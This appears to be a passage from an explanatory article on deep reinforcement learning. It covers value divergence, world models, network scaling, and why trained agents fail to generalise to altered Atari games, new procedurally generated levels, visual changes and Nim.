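A smaller step size only delays this. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the same growth takes almost 1,000 updates.

Taking away any one part of the triad stops the growth:

- With a table in place of the shared weight, the second state's estimate stays at 2, and the first one's settles at 1.8. Both are wrong, but neither runs away.
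- Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, 0, and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9.
- With on-policy data, the program also updates the second state whenever the agent passes through it. If the episode ends there, that update multiplies $w$ by 0.6, which more than cancels the increase from the first state.

With a target network, the weight still diverges here, but more slowly, as van Hasselt and colleagues note. While the copy is frozen at $w = 1$, the first state's estimate moves towards 1.8. Once the program refreshes the copy, the estimate can move towards 3.24, and so on.

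This example has no deep network, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the danger already exists in small, classical problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it arises because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective. Every change to the weights also changes the targets, which stay fixed in ordinary training.

To study why DQN worked despite having all three ingredients, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. The agents' rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and any larger estimate had to be wrong.

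Plain Q-learning produced such impossible estimates in 61% of runs. Estimates often rose above a million, but they usually came back down and never grew without limit. With a second adjustable weight, the estimates in the two-state example also shoot up and then return to 0. A flexible enough network can apparently separate states that it first lumped together, although nothing guarantees this.

Target networks made the estimates much more reliable, as did using several real rewards before bootstrapping. With plain Q-learning, impossible estimates appeared in 94% of runs that bootstrapped after one step and in 21% of runs that bootstrapped after ten. Agents in runs with impossible estimates also tended to play worse. Each run covered only about 20 million frames, so the experiments are better evidence about early training than about finished agents.

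With plain Q-learning, larger networks produced impossible value estimates in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for small networks. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a network with more capacity might behave more like a lookup table. Despite their instability, the larger networks achieved the best scores.

### Learning a model of the environment

Q-learning and PPO learn which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict what the environment will do next. AlphaZero could look ahead because it was given the rules of the game. A world model is a learned substitute for such rules, and DreamerV3 is probably the best-known agent that uses one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

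DreamerV3 compresses each observation into a compact internal state and learns to predict the next internal state and the reward for any action. It then trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences generated by this model. Real experience is stored in a replay memory and used to keep improving the model. Training on imagined sequences lets the agent learn more from each real step, but errors in the model carry over into the policy. If the walls of a maze move, the agent keeps practising with the old walls until it has collected new data.

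The first Dreamer agent could only handle tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling simulated joints, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari. DreamerV3 uses one fixed configuration, including a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, for all its benchmarks. These include two- and three-dimensional worlds, camera images and joint readings, and continuous and discrete actions.

Much of the engineering deals with differences in scale between tasks. DQN's developers had treated every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, which allowed one step size for all games but hid the difference between a small prize and a large one. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers instead. For its observations, it uses the function

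$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. The order is preserved, but no single task produces numbers that overwhelm the training.

DreamerV3 works on many tasks with the same settings, which is good evidence that nobody tailored the algorithm to one benchmark. Reusing settings is also useful because finding the right ones usually takes many training runs, which may be impractical on a real machine. But DreamerV3 learns new weights for each task, so its results aren't evidence that an agent trained on one task can do another.

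*Flying on Imagination* (2026) shows why it matters to distinguish a training configuration that works in many environments from a trained model that does. The study trained DreamerV3-style world models for a quadrotor drone, one for each environment. Model quality depended far more on design and training choices than on the environment, so the same configuration could be used in every environment without retuning. The study also tested each model in all the environments to see whether it worked outside its own.

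### Do bigger networks help?

Larger networks have steadily improved language models, but in reinforcement learning, simply adding parameters often makes an agent worse. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described this as a difficult problem. Remedies researchers have tried include removing connections during training, dividing the network into specialised parts, and training value functions to predict categories rather than a single number.

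*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrowed down where enlarging a network harms performance, using 20 Atari games and networks up to eight times the usual width. The suspected source was the bottleneck, where the image-processing layers pass their output to the layers that estimate values. Enlarging only this part reduced performance about as much as enlarging the whole network. This suggests that the problem lies in how the network organises visual information, rather than in its size as such.

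With a suitable setup, the benefits of scale can be predictable. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that forecast large training runs from small ones, to off-policy methods that bootstrap. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted them to an actor-critic method in two games with randomly generated levels, Starpilot and Craftax. Its forecasts held for runs with up to 100 times as much computation, and following them produced a new record in Craftax. But the best network size in Craftax did not grow steadily with the computing budget, so enlarging the network would have been a poor choice at some budgets.

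By 2026, reinforcement learning could make use of scale. But these scaling laws forecast results only in the game researchers fitted them to, so a forecast for Craftax can't be used to predict how the same agent would do in Starpilot.

### New states, same environment

DQN learned to handle situations it had not met. In the 2013 tests, Mnih and colleagues replaced 5% of its actions with random ones, which kept pushing it off its usual path. An agent that had memorised one winning sequence would have failed. They contrast DQN with an earlier evolutionary method that found a fixed sequence of moves exploiting a particular game. They thought such a sequence was unlikely to work under small random disturbances.

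DQN's loss is an average over its replay memory, and the memory of an agent learning Breakout contains only Breakout. A network that values every Breakout screen correctly and produces nonsense for everything else has the lowest possible loss. PPO's objective has the same limit because it averages over what the policy encounters in its training environment. A world model that learns from a single environment is also limited in this way.

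Richer input doesn't remove this limit. A deep network that receives a picture of the whole maze could learn to work out a route from the positions of the walls, but if the walls never move during training, the training objective doesn't favour that over memorising a route.

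## How do trained agents perform when the game changes?

Researchers can test how well a trained agent copes with change by altering a game and letting the agent play it without further learning. The agent's score usually drops a lot, though some of the changes are as small as moving a paddle by a few pixels.

### Breakout with a few things moved

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an agent on 200,000 frames of Breakout and then had it play altered versions. The agent used A3C, an actor-critic method that learns from several copies of the game at once. The researchers compared it with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules about how objects affect one another, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and plans its moves with those rules. The Schema Network receives a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, so the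 researchers also trained an A3C agent with that extra information.

| Altered version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

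The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the original game, so raising the paddle didn't hurt its performance. The A3C agents did far worse than the Schema Network on every changed version, even though their figures are averages of the best two out of five training attempts. But Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for the original game, so we can't tell how much skill those agents lost when the game changed.

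One could also object that some of these tests are unfair, since the researchers themselves say that the altered layouts need different policies. An agent that trains with only one ball can't learn which of three to chase, however long it practises. With the raised paddle, though, the agent still has to get under the ball, and the controls work as before. If it fails that test, it must have learned something narrower than getting under the ball.

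So for each of these tests we should ask whether the alteration changes the right action.

A further experiment by Kansky and colleagues is easier to interpret, because the agents had the chance to learn in training everything they needed for the test. In training, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost a point, in random arrangements. In the test, the colours kept their values, but all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The A3C agents showed no preference for either side. They averaged −3.8 with the image alone and 1.6 with the object information, against 5.8 for the Schema Network.

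### The console's own game modes

Many Atari games came with alternative modes that change the speed, appearance or visibility of things on the screen. Game designers made these modes decades ago to entertain people, so they weren't devised to make learning agents look bad. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on other modes. They also trained agents from scratch on each of those modes for the same number of frames, which shows what DQN can achieve there.

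| Game and altered mode | Original mode | Altered mode, no further training | Altered mode, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
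| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 |

The last column shows that greater difficulty alone can't explain most of these results. An agent trained and tested on Space Invaders with moving shields scored slightly higher than one trained and tested on the original, but an agent trained on the original lost almost two thirds of its score when tested with moving shields.

Invisible bricks and aliens are arguably an unfair test, because the agent has to act without information it always had in training. Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, is a better test because going up while avoiding cars is a sensible policy in every mode. With more and faster traffic, the trained DQN agent scored 0.2, while repeating the single best action regardless of what was on the screen scored 5.0.

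Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. In the modes with heavier traffic, its score at first rose along with its score in the original game, but later fell while the original score kept improving. This is the classic pattern of overfitting, and the final agent was worse at the altered game than an earlier version of itself.

Regularisation helped in Freeway, where it raised the score with heavier traffic from 0.2 to 5.8 and the score with cars that change speed from 15.8 to 20.6. Elsewhere the results were mixed. The score with moving shields rose to 456, but the score with invisible bricks fell to 31.

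Regularisation had a clearer benefit when the agent could keep learning. After another 50 million frames in Freeway's heavier traffic, the regularised agent scored 25.4, while an agent trained only on that mode for 100 million frames scored 7.5. The regularised network had evidently learned something reusable, even though its policy failed at first. What it learned may have been little more than a tendency to move up, which leads the agent to its first rewards sooner.

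### Easier versions of the same games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made the games easier, because harder games lower people's scores too. In their version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, where a mother has to reach her joey, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In Pong, the opponent stays where it is after returning the ball.

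The researchers changed the games by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory during play. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations of 33 games. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), showed that agents can learn to play such variations when trained directly on them.

For 15 games, the researchers compared agents with 128 or 134 people recruited online (the paper gives both numbers). Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played the easier version for 15 minutes. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

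People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its score on 10 of them, and the others, including DQN and PPO, lost more. IMPALA is an actor-critic method for training on many machines at once, and it had a more complex network than the other agents.

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image were unaffected by changes of colour. The performance of one type, which chooses its actions with decision trees, fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops, so reading the screen isn't the only problem.

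People did worse in only two games, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, where the change affected what the player should do. In the altered Bank Heist, police chase the player constantly but each robbery earns a larger reward, and the altered Ms. Pac-Man has a different maze. In Pong, by contrast, the agent still has to hit the ball, whatever the opponent does. Its score falls because it had been using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was.

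Blüml and colleagues selected the 15 variations from those on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. The comparison therefore shows that such failures exist in many games, but not how common they are among all possible changes. On a broader set of about 30 variations of 17 games, every method still lost a significant part of its score, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of human experts.

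### New levels from the same generator

All these agents had trained on a single version of their game. If the same generator produces both the training and test levels, a change in the task can't be the reason an agent fails.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on simple mazes and tested them on unseen ones. Agents that all earned the best possible reward in training could differ drastically on the unseen mazes, so the training score did not show which of them had learned to solve mazes in general. Adding randomness, for example to the agent's starting position or actions, did not reliably prevent overfitting or even reveal it. DQN's success with 5% random actions is therefore weaker evidence that it generalises, since an agent can recover from small disturbances and still fail on levels it wasn't trained on.

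Cobbe and colleagues measured how the problem depends on the number of training levels. For their 2018 paper they created CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far end of the level. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, so it met a new level in every episode.

Agents trained on few levels almost always reached the coin in training but failed much more often on new levels. Test scores rose towards training scores as the number of training levels grew, but the gap was substantial below 4,000 levels and still visible at 16,000. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best on new ones. All nine agents played the same game and used the same learning method, so this agent's success shows that the others could have learned a more general policy, but their training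 levels didn't require one.

A year later, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones.

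In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, the training score rose as more levels were added. This was unexpected because in supervised learning the training score usually falls as the training set grows and there is more to memorise. The researchers attribute the rise to a natural curriculum, since a larger set contains more levels that are about right for the agent's current ability.

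### Changing only the picture

New levels differ from old ones in both layout and appearance, so you can't tell from a low test score which of the two caused it. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) separated them in *KAGE-Bench*, using a platform game in which they could change one visual feature at a time. The agent has to run and jump to the right. The physics, rewards and layout are the same in training and testing, so the correct action in every situation is the same too.

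We can write this down exactly. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, $o$ the image the agent receives, and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ the probability of that image under visual setting $\xi$. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

Suppose the agent has to jump over a gap. If it jumps 95% of the time against a black background and 10% against a purple one, playing with the purple background is the same as playing the original game with a policy that rarely jumps. Any loss of performance must come from such changes in behaviour, because the rest of the game is the same.

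The researchers trained PPO agents for 25 million steps and tested them on 34 pairs of settings, with ten runs for each pair. The table gives the average share of episodes in which the agent reached the end of the course. The last column shows how much of its original success rate the agent lost.

| What changed | Training setting | Changed setting | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness, hue or noise | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
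| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Colour of the platforms | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
| Distracting figures | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

These averages hide large differences. Adding 27 types of background character made no difference, but seven shapes that looked just like the agent cost it 92% of its success. A policy that blindly holds down "right" and "jump" finishes 59% of the time, which is well above what the trained agents managed with new filters, lighting, platform colours or backgrounds. (It earns a terrible return, however, because every jump carries a penalty.)

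With the filters on, the agents covered only about 12% less distance. But the game counts an episode as a success only if the agent covers almost the whole course in the time allowed, so a small loss of skill can turn success into failure. Someone who looked only at the distance would miss most of the drop in performance.

The order of the table depends partly on the researchers' choices. They picked the 34 pairs after a pilot study to cover both mild and severe failures, and no common scale exists for comparing a complete reversal of hues with a new costume for the agent. The platform entry comes from a single pair, cyan and red. We can be more confident that purely visual changes can make a policy fail badly than that lighting changes generally do more harm than background changes.

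An agent can also fail on a new background even when the right action stays the same. An agent trained only on black lost 98.9% of its success on a mixture of purple, lime and indigo, while one trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%. A person who had only seen this game with a black background would still assume that the colour is irrelevant, because they know about other games and the world. The agent trained only on black had no such knowledge, and its training gave it no evidence that colour doesn't matter.

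Cherepanov and colleagues also tried several standard methods for making agents robust to visual changes. Covering parts of the training images with random colours improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large gaps remained. Agents trained on shifted or cropped images didn't learn the game at all, probably because they need exact screen positions to time their jumps.

### Nim and the rule that self-play misses

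An agent can also fail to find a general rule even when the game stays the same. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The journal *Machine Learning* published the paper in 2026 (Queen Mary University of London, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, 2026).

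Nim has had a complete solution for more than a century. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, there is a move that makes every count even, and it wins. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
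| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last counts are odd. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes them 0 and 4, so that move wins. The same rule works for any number of heaps of any size.

The program learned this opening move and gave it a probability of 97.9%. But in a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap, it gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. Its search did not find the right move even after more than four million simulated lines of play. With seven heaps, the move the network rated most probable was hardly more likely to be right than a random one.

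Zhou and Riis also measured how often the network could tell a winning position from a losing one. Its accuracy was 90% with five heaps, just over 60% with six and close to 50% with seven. They treat 50% as the level of guessing, but a network that called every five-heap position a win would also be right 90% of the time, because by the rule above only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions are losing ones. This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, so the results for choosing moves are better evidence.

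Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. In games with five heaps, the program chose the right move about twice as often when the researchers replaced the network with a lookup table. They then changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. It could therefore learn a simple rule from the same board and kind of practice, but not one that depends on whether counts are odd or even. Such a rule is hard for a network that learns from similar examples, because adding one counter can change which player should win.

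In their Nim experiments, Zhou and Riis used a small network and at most 100 simulated lines per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. They write that they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim, and they suggest that a network that ignores the order of the heaps might do better. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it presents their paper as describing an entire category of games where AlphaZero's training method fails.

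But much larger programs have blind spots too. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, examined over a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves.

The network's input also affects performance in Nim. On *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, Riis compares a network that receives only the current board with one that also receives the previous position. The network with only the current board tends to stay near chance, while the other can learn how to answer the opponent's last move, which is easier than working out the whole board from scratch.

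## Why does maximising training reward not produce general behaviour?

Reinforcement learning scores a policy only on the situations that come up in training. Two policies that act alike in those situations earn the same reward, even if one fails everywhere else. The CoinRun agents trained on few levels are an example.

### Many policies, one training score

Suppose an agent has to push a cart back to a mark on the floor. It receives two sensor readings, $o_1$ and $o_2$, and in training both equal the cart's distance from the mark, $s$. The right push is $-s$, and the policy computes its push from a weighted sum of the readings:

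$$a = -(w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2)$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 give the right push every time. The agent then moves to a level where the second sensor is wired backwards, so it reads $-s$.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Push in training | Push in the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $-s$ | $-s$ |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | $-s$ | $-0.5s$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $-s$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $-s$ | $s$ |

A learner that starts with both weights at zero and follows the gradient ends up with 0.5 for each, because the readings are identical in training and every update changes both weights equally. Its training score is perfect, but in the new level it doesn't push at all. More practice on the same level won't help, but adding a single training level with the reversed sensor would, since only a policy that ignores the second reading works in both levels.

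Nothing in the original training level shows that the first sensor is the one to trust. If the first sensor had had the faulty wiring, the best policy would have been to rely entirely on the second. This is why Kirk and colleagues consider generalisation underspecified without further assumptions. They compare this to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no optimisation method beats the others on average across all possible problems. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same difficulty in supervised learning, where many models may fit the data but few may capture the rule behind them.

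The cart is a small version of a control problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). At each step, the agent received 100 numbers that described the state the same way in every level and 1,000 that described it in a way that changed between levels. With only one training level, many policies were equally good. For a simplified version with a single step, the researchers proved that gradient descent can't remove the policy's dependence on the level-specific numbers. In the full version, the generalisation gap grew as they added more of these numbers.

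When many policies maximise training reward, the network's design affects which one training finds. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on the same 100 levels of CoinRun. Thirteen of them reached a training score of 10, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5.

Larger networks can memorise less than smaller ones. Song and colleagues showed three image-processing networks of different sizes only the level-specific part of the observation, so the networks had to memorise to score well. In one control task, the smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, while the largest could not memorise even two. They attribute this to implicit regularisation, in which some network designs lead training towards simpler solutions without any explicit penalty. The effect may not be universal, since earlier maze experiments found that networks with more parameters memorised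 more.

### Cues that happen to work

The cart's second sensor is an artificial trap, but ordinary games contain similar ones by accident. Song and colleagues found one in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where they trained agents on 47 levels and rewarded them for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard. The game has no randomness, so an agent that plays a level the same way each time can use the timer to tell where it is and which move comes next. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the point at which they stopped training the agents that saw the whole screen.

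In an unseen level, the timer gives no information about the obstacles ahead. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Results varied by about 40 between runs, so this modest improvement is probably real. The agent also used clouds and background textures, which are misleading cues that scroll past as Sonic advances.

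Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent overfits to parts of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. They describe what the agent sees in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\left(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\right)$$

where $f$ is the part that keeps its meaning across levels, $g_\theta$ is the part specific to the level, and $h$ combines them into one image. If only $g_\theta$ changes, a policy that ignores it earns the same reward in every level. But training doesn't favour such a policy if $g_\theta$ also predicts the right move in all the training levels.

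The black background in KAGE-Bench, by contrast, never changed during training, so it couldn't have helped the agent choose its moves. An agent may therefore fail because it learned to use a cue, or because it never had to learn to ignore one.

### Predicting the score takes more detail than playing

Level-specific cues can also enter a policy through the value function, or critic. When the input is an image, the policy and the critic often share most of a network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing is harmful because the critic needs details that make the policy worse.

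They illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, one of the Procgen games. Both levels open with the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, and in both the agent should go right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Finishing earns a reward of 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can get both values right only by recognising the level, for example by its black or blue background. If the actor shares the critic's network, its decisions may come to depend on the background too.

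Raileanu and Fergus looked for this effect by training PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones, but their critics made larger errors. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because training on more levels could increase the critic's errors by making level lengths harder to memorise, and separately improve the agent's scores by giving the actor more varied practice.

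Changing the network is a better test. Raileanu and Fergus gave the actor and the critic separate networks. Separation alone isn't enough, because the actor's own training signal is too noisy for it to learn useful features from images, so they also trained the actor's network to predict the advantage of each action rather than the value of the state. The advantage is a relative measure, so it depends less on how many steps remain. The resulting agent scored lower than its strongest competitor on Procgen's training levels but higher on new levels. A variant with separate networks whose actor still predicted values did worse on new levels. This suggests that predicting values was itself part of the problem.

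Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a network's internal features reveal about which level the agent is in. In a PPO agent trained on Procgen, separating the two networks reduced this information by 20% in the actor and increased it by 35% in the critic, compared with a shared network. They also derived an upper limit on the generalisation gap:

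$$\text{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A; L)$ is the information that the actor's features contain about the level, and $D$ is a constant that reflects the range of possible returns. If the features contained no information about the level, the agent would do at least as well on new levels as on its training levels. But even a perfect actor's features usually contain some. For example, if one level requires more jumps than another, features that indicate when to jump also help identify the level. The formula gives only an upper limit, so an actor whose features identify the level won't necessarily fail on new ones.

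Information about the level can help an agent generalise, as long as only the critic gets it. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic the index number of each training level and hid it from the actor. Across the 16 Procgen games, this raised the return on unseen levels by 21.2% or 40.8%, depending on how they built the critic. Only the actor plays the test levels, so the agent doesn't need an index number for a new one.

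Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to more reliable updates rather than less overfitting. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one, and the policy still picks at random. The average reward is 0.8 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one, but a critic that can't distinguish the levels predicts 0.5 for both.

| Action tried | Reward | Compared with the critic's 0.5 | Compared with the level's own average |
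|---|---|---|---|
| Best action, hard level | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Worst action, easy level | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

With the shared prediction, training makes the worst action in the easy level more likely and the best action in the hard level less likely. Averaged over many samples, the updates still improve the policy, and Liu and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting it eventually settles on the best action. But real training runs are finite, and the policy can spend much of that time getting worse. Some poor scores on new levels that look like overfitting may therefore come from inefficient training.

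### Small mistakes add up

An agent's mistake changes the situation the agent has to deal with next. This doesn't happen to a program that labels photographs, because labelling one wrong has no effect on which photograph comes next.

Consider an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps, independently of what came before. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

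With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 90%, and with 3% it would be about 5%. An agent that is almost flawless on its training levels may therefore rarely complete a new level without an error, even if its error rate is only a few percentage points higher there.

The chance of making no errors is not always the same as the chance of success. DQN still played Atari games well when 5% of its actions were random, although at that rate fewer than 1% of 100-step stretches contain no random action. Errors do more damage when they lead the agent to states it hasn't practised. There, it is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from familiar states.

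Researchers have studied this problem closely in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. A good expert rarely makes mistakes, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how a single mistake can lead the learner to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes more mistakes. The paper applies a method called DAgger, which lets the learner act for itself and then retrains it on the situations it reached, using the expert's actions for those situations as the correct answers. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), DAgger's main advantage is that the expert teaches the learner how to recover from its past mistakes.

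A reinforcement learning agent learns from the situations its own actions lead to, so it practises recovering from its mistakes. But it practises this only in the training levels, and it makes fewer mistakes there as it improves. Once an agent has settled on a route through a maze, it gets little further experience of the other corridors. If it takes a wrong turn in a new maze, it may have to rely on the part of its policy that training has shaped the least.

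### A fully visible task can still hide something

An agent might learn the wrong kind of policy for new situations even if it tried every action in every training situation and could see the full state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even when the new situations come from the same distribution as the training ones.

One of their examples is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough practice, the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, a strategy that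 was not the best choice in any training zoo.

The map contains all the necessary information, but the robot doesn't know for certain how to interpret it, so the location of the otters is partly hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent experienced in training, and let $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability, given that experience, that the true environment is $\mathcal{M}$. Each episode takes place in one environment drawn from this distribution, and the agent has to act without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues call this partially observable MDP the epistemic POMDP, because its partial observability comes from gaps in the agent's knowledge.

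The expected return of a policy in this model is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

Training data leaves an agent uncertain about which environment it will face at test time. If the probabilities assigned to environments before training were sound, a policy's expected return at test time is its average return across the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities given the training data. The policy that maximises this average is the best policy for a partially observed task, even when every possible environment is fully observable in itself. Standard training instead looks for the best policy in the training environments, where this uncertainty doesn't arise.

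Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and sees the same picture again, for up to 20 guesses. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and filled its replay memory with every possible guess for every picture, so lack of exploration couldn't explain a failure. On new pictures, DQN either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended.

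One experiment compared DQN with two simple alternatives on a picture-labelling task. The first alternative uses DQN's first guess, then guesses at random if that was wrong. The second tries the labels in order, from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on new ones.

For example, suppose the agent should believe that a new picture has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a coat. If it always guesses "shirt", it is right on the first guess in 60% of cases and never succeeds in the other 40%.

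An agent without memory can avoid getting stuck by choosing at random. If it guesses "shirt" with probability $p$ each time, it needs on average $1/p$ guesses when the answer is a shirt and $1/(1-p)$ when it is a coat. The overall average is

$$\frac{0.6}{p} + \frac{0.4}{1-p}$$

Ghosh and colleagues show that the best choice makes the probability of each guess proportional to the square root of the belief in it. Here this gives

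$$p = \frac{\sqrt{0.6}}{\sqrt{0.6} + \sqrt{0.4}} \approx 0.55$$

and an average of about 1.98 guesses. An agent that remembers its first guess can do better by trying "shirt" and then, if necessary, "coat". It needs $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ guesses on average.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt", with a limit of 20 guesses | 8.6 | 8.0 |
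| Best random strategy without memory | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| "Shirt", then "coat" | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If the agent had only one guess, as is usual in image classification, "shirt" would be the best answer. When the agent has to act repeatedly, its uncertainty also affects what it should do after a wrong guess. On the training pictures, the agent can learn every label with certainty, so it never needs a second guess. Giving it a memory would let it try a different label after each wrong guess, but this strategy would still earn no extra reward on the training pictures.

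Even a policy that is optimal in nearly all possible environments can do worse than acting at random, as Ghosh and colleagues prove using examples of the following form. Suppose pressing a button earns 1 point in 99% of the environments that the agent considers possible, and loses 199 points in the other 1%. Always pressing is the best policy in almost every environment, but it loses 1 point on average. Tossing a coin to decide loses half a point on average, and never pressing loses nothing.

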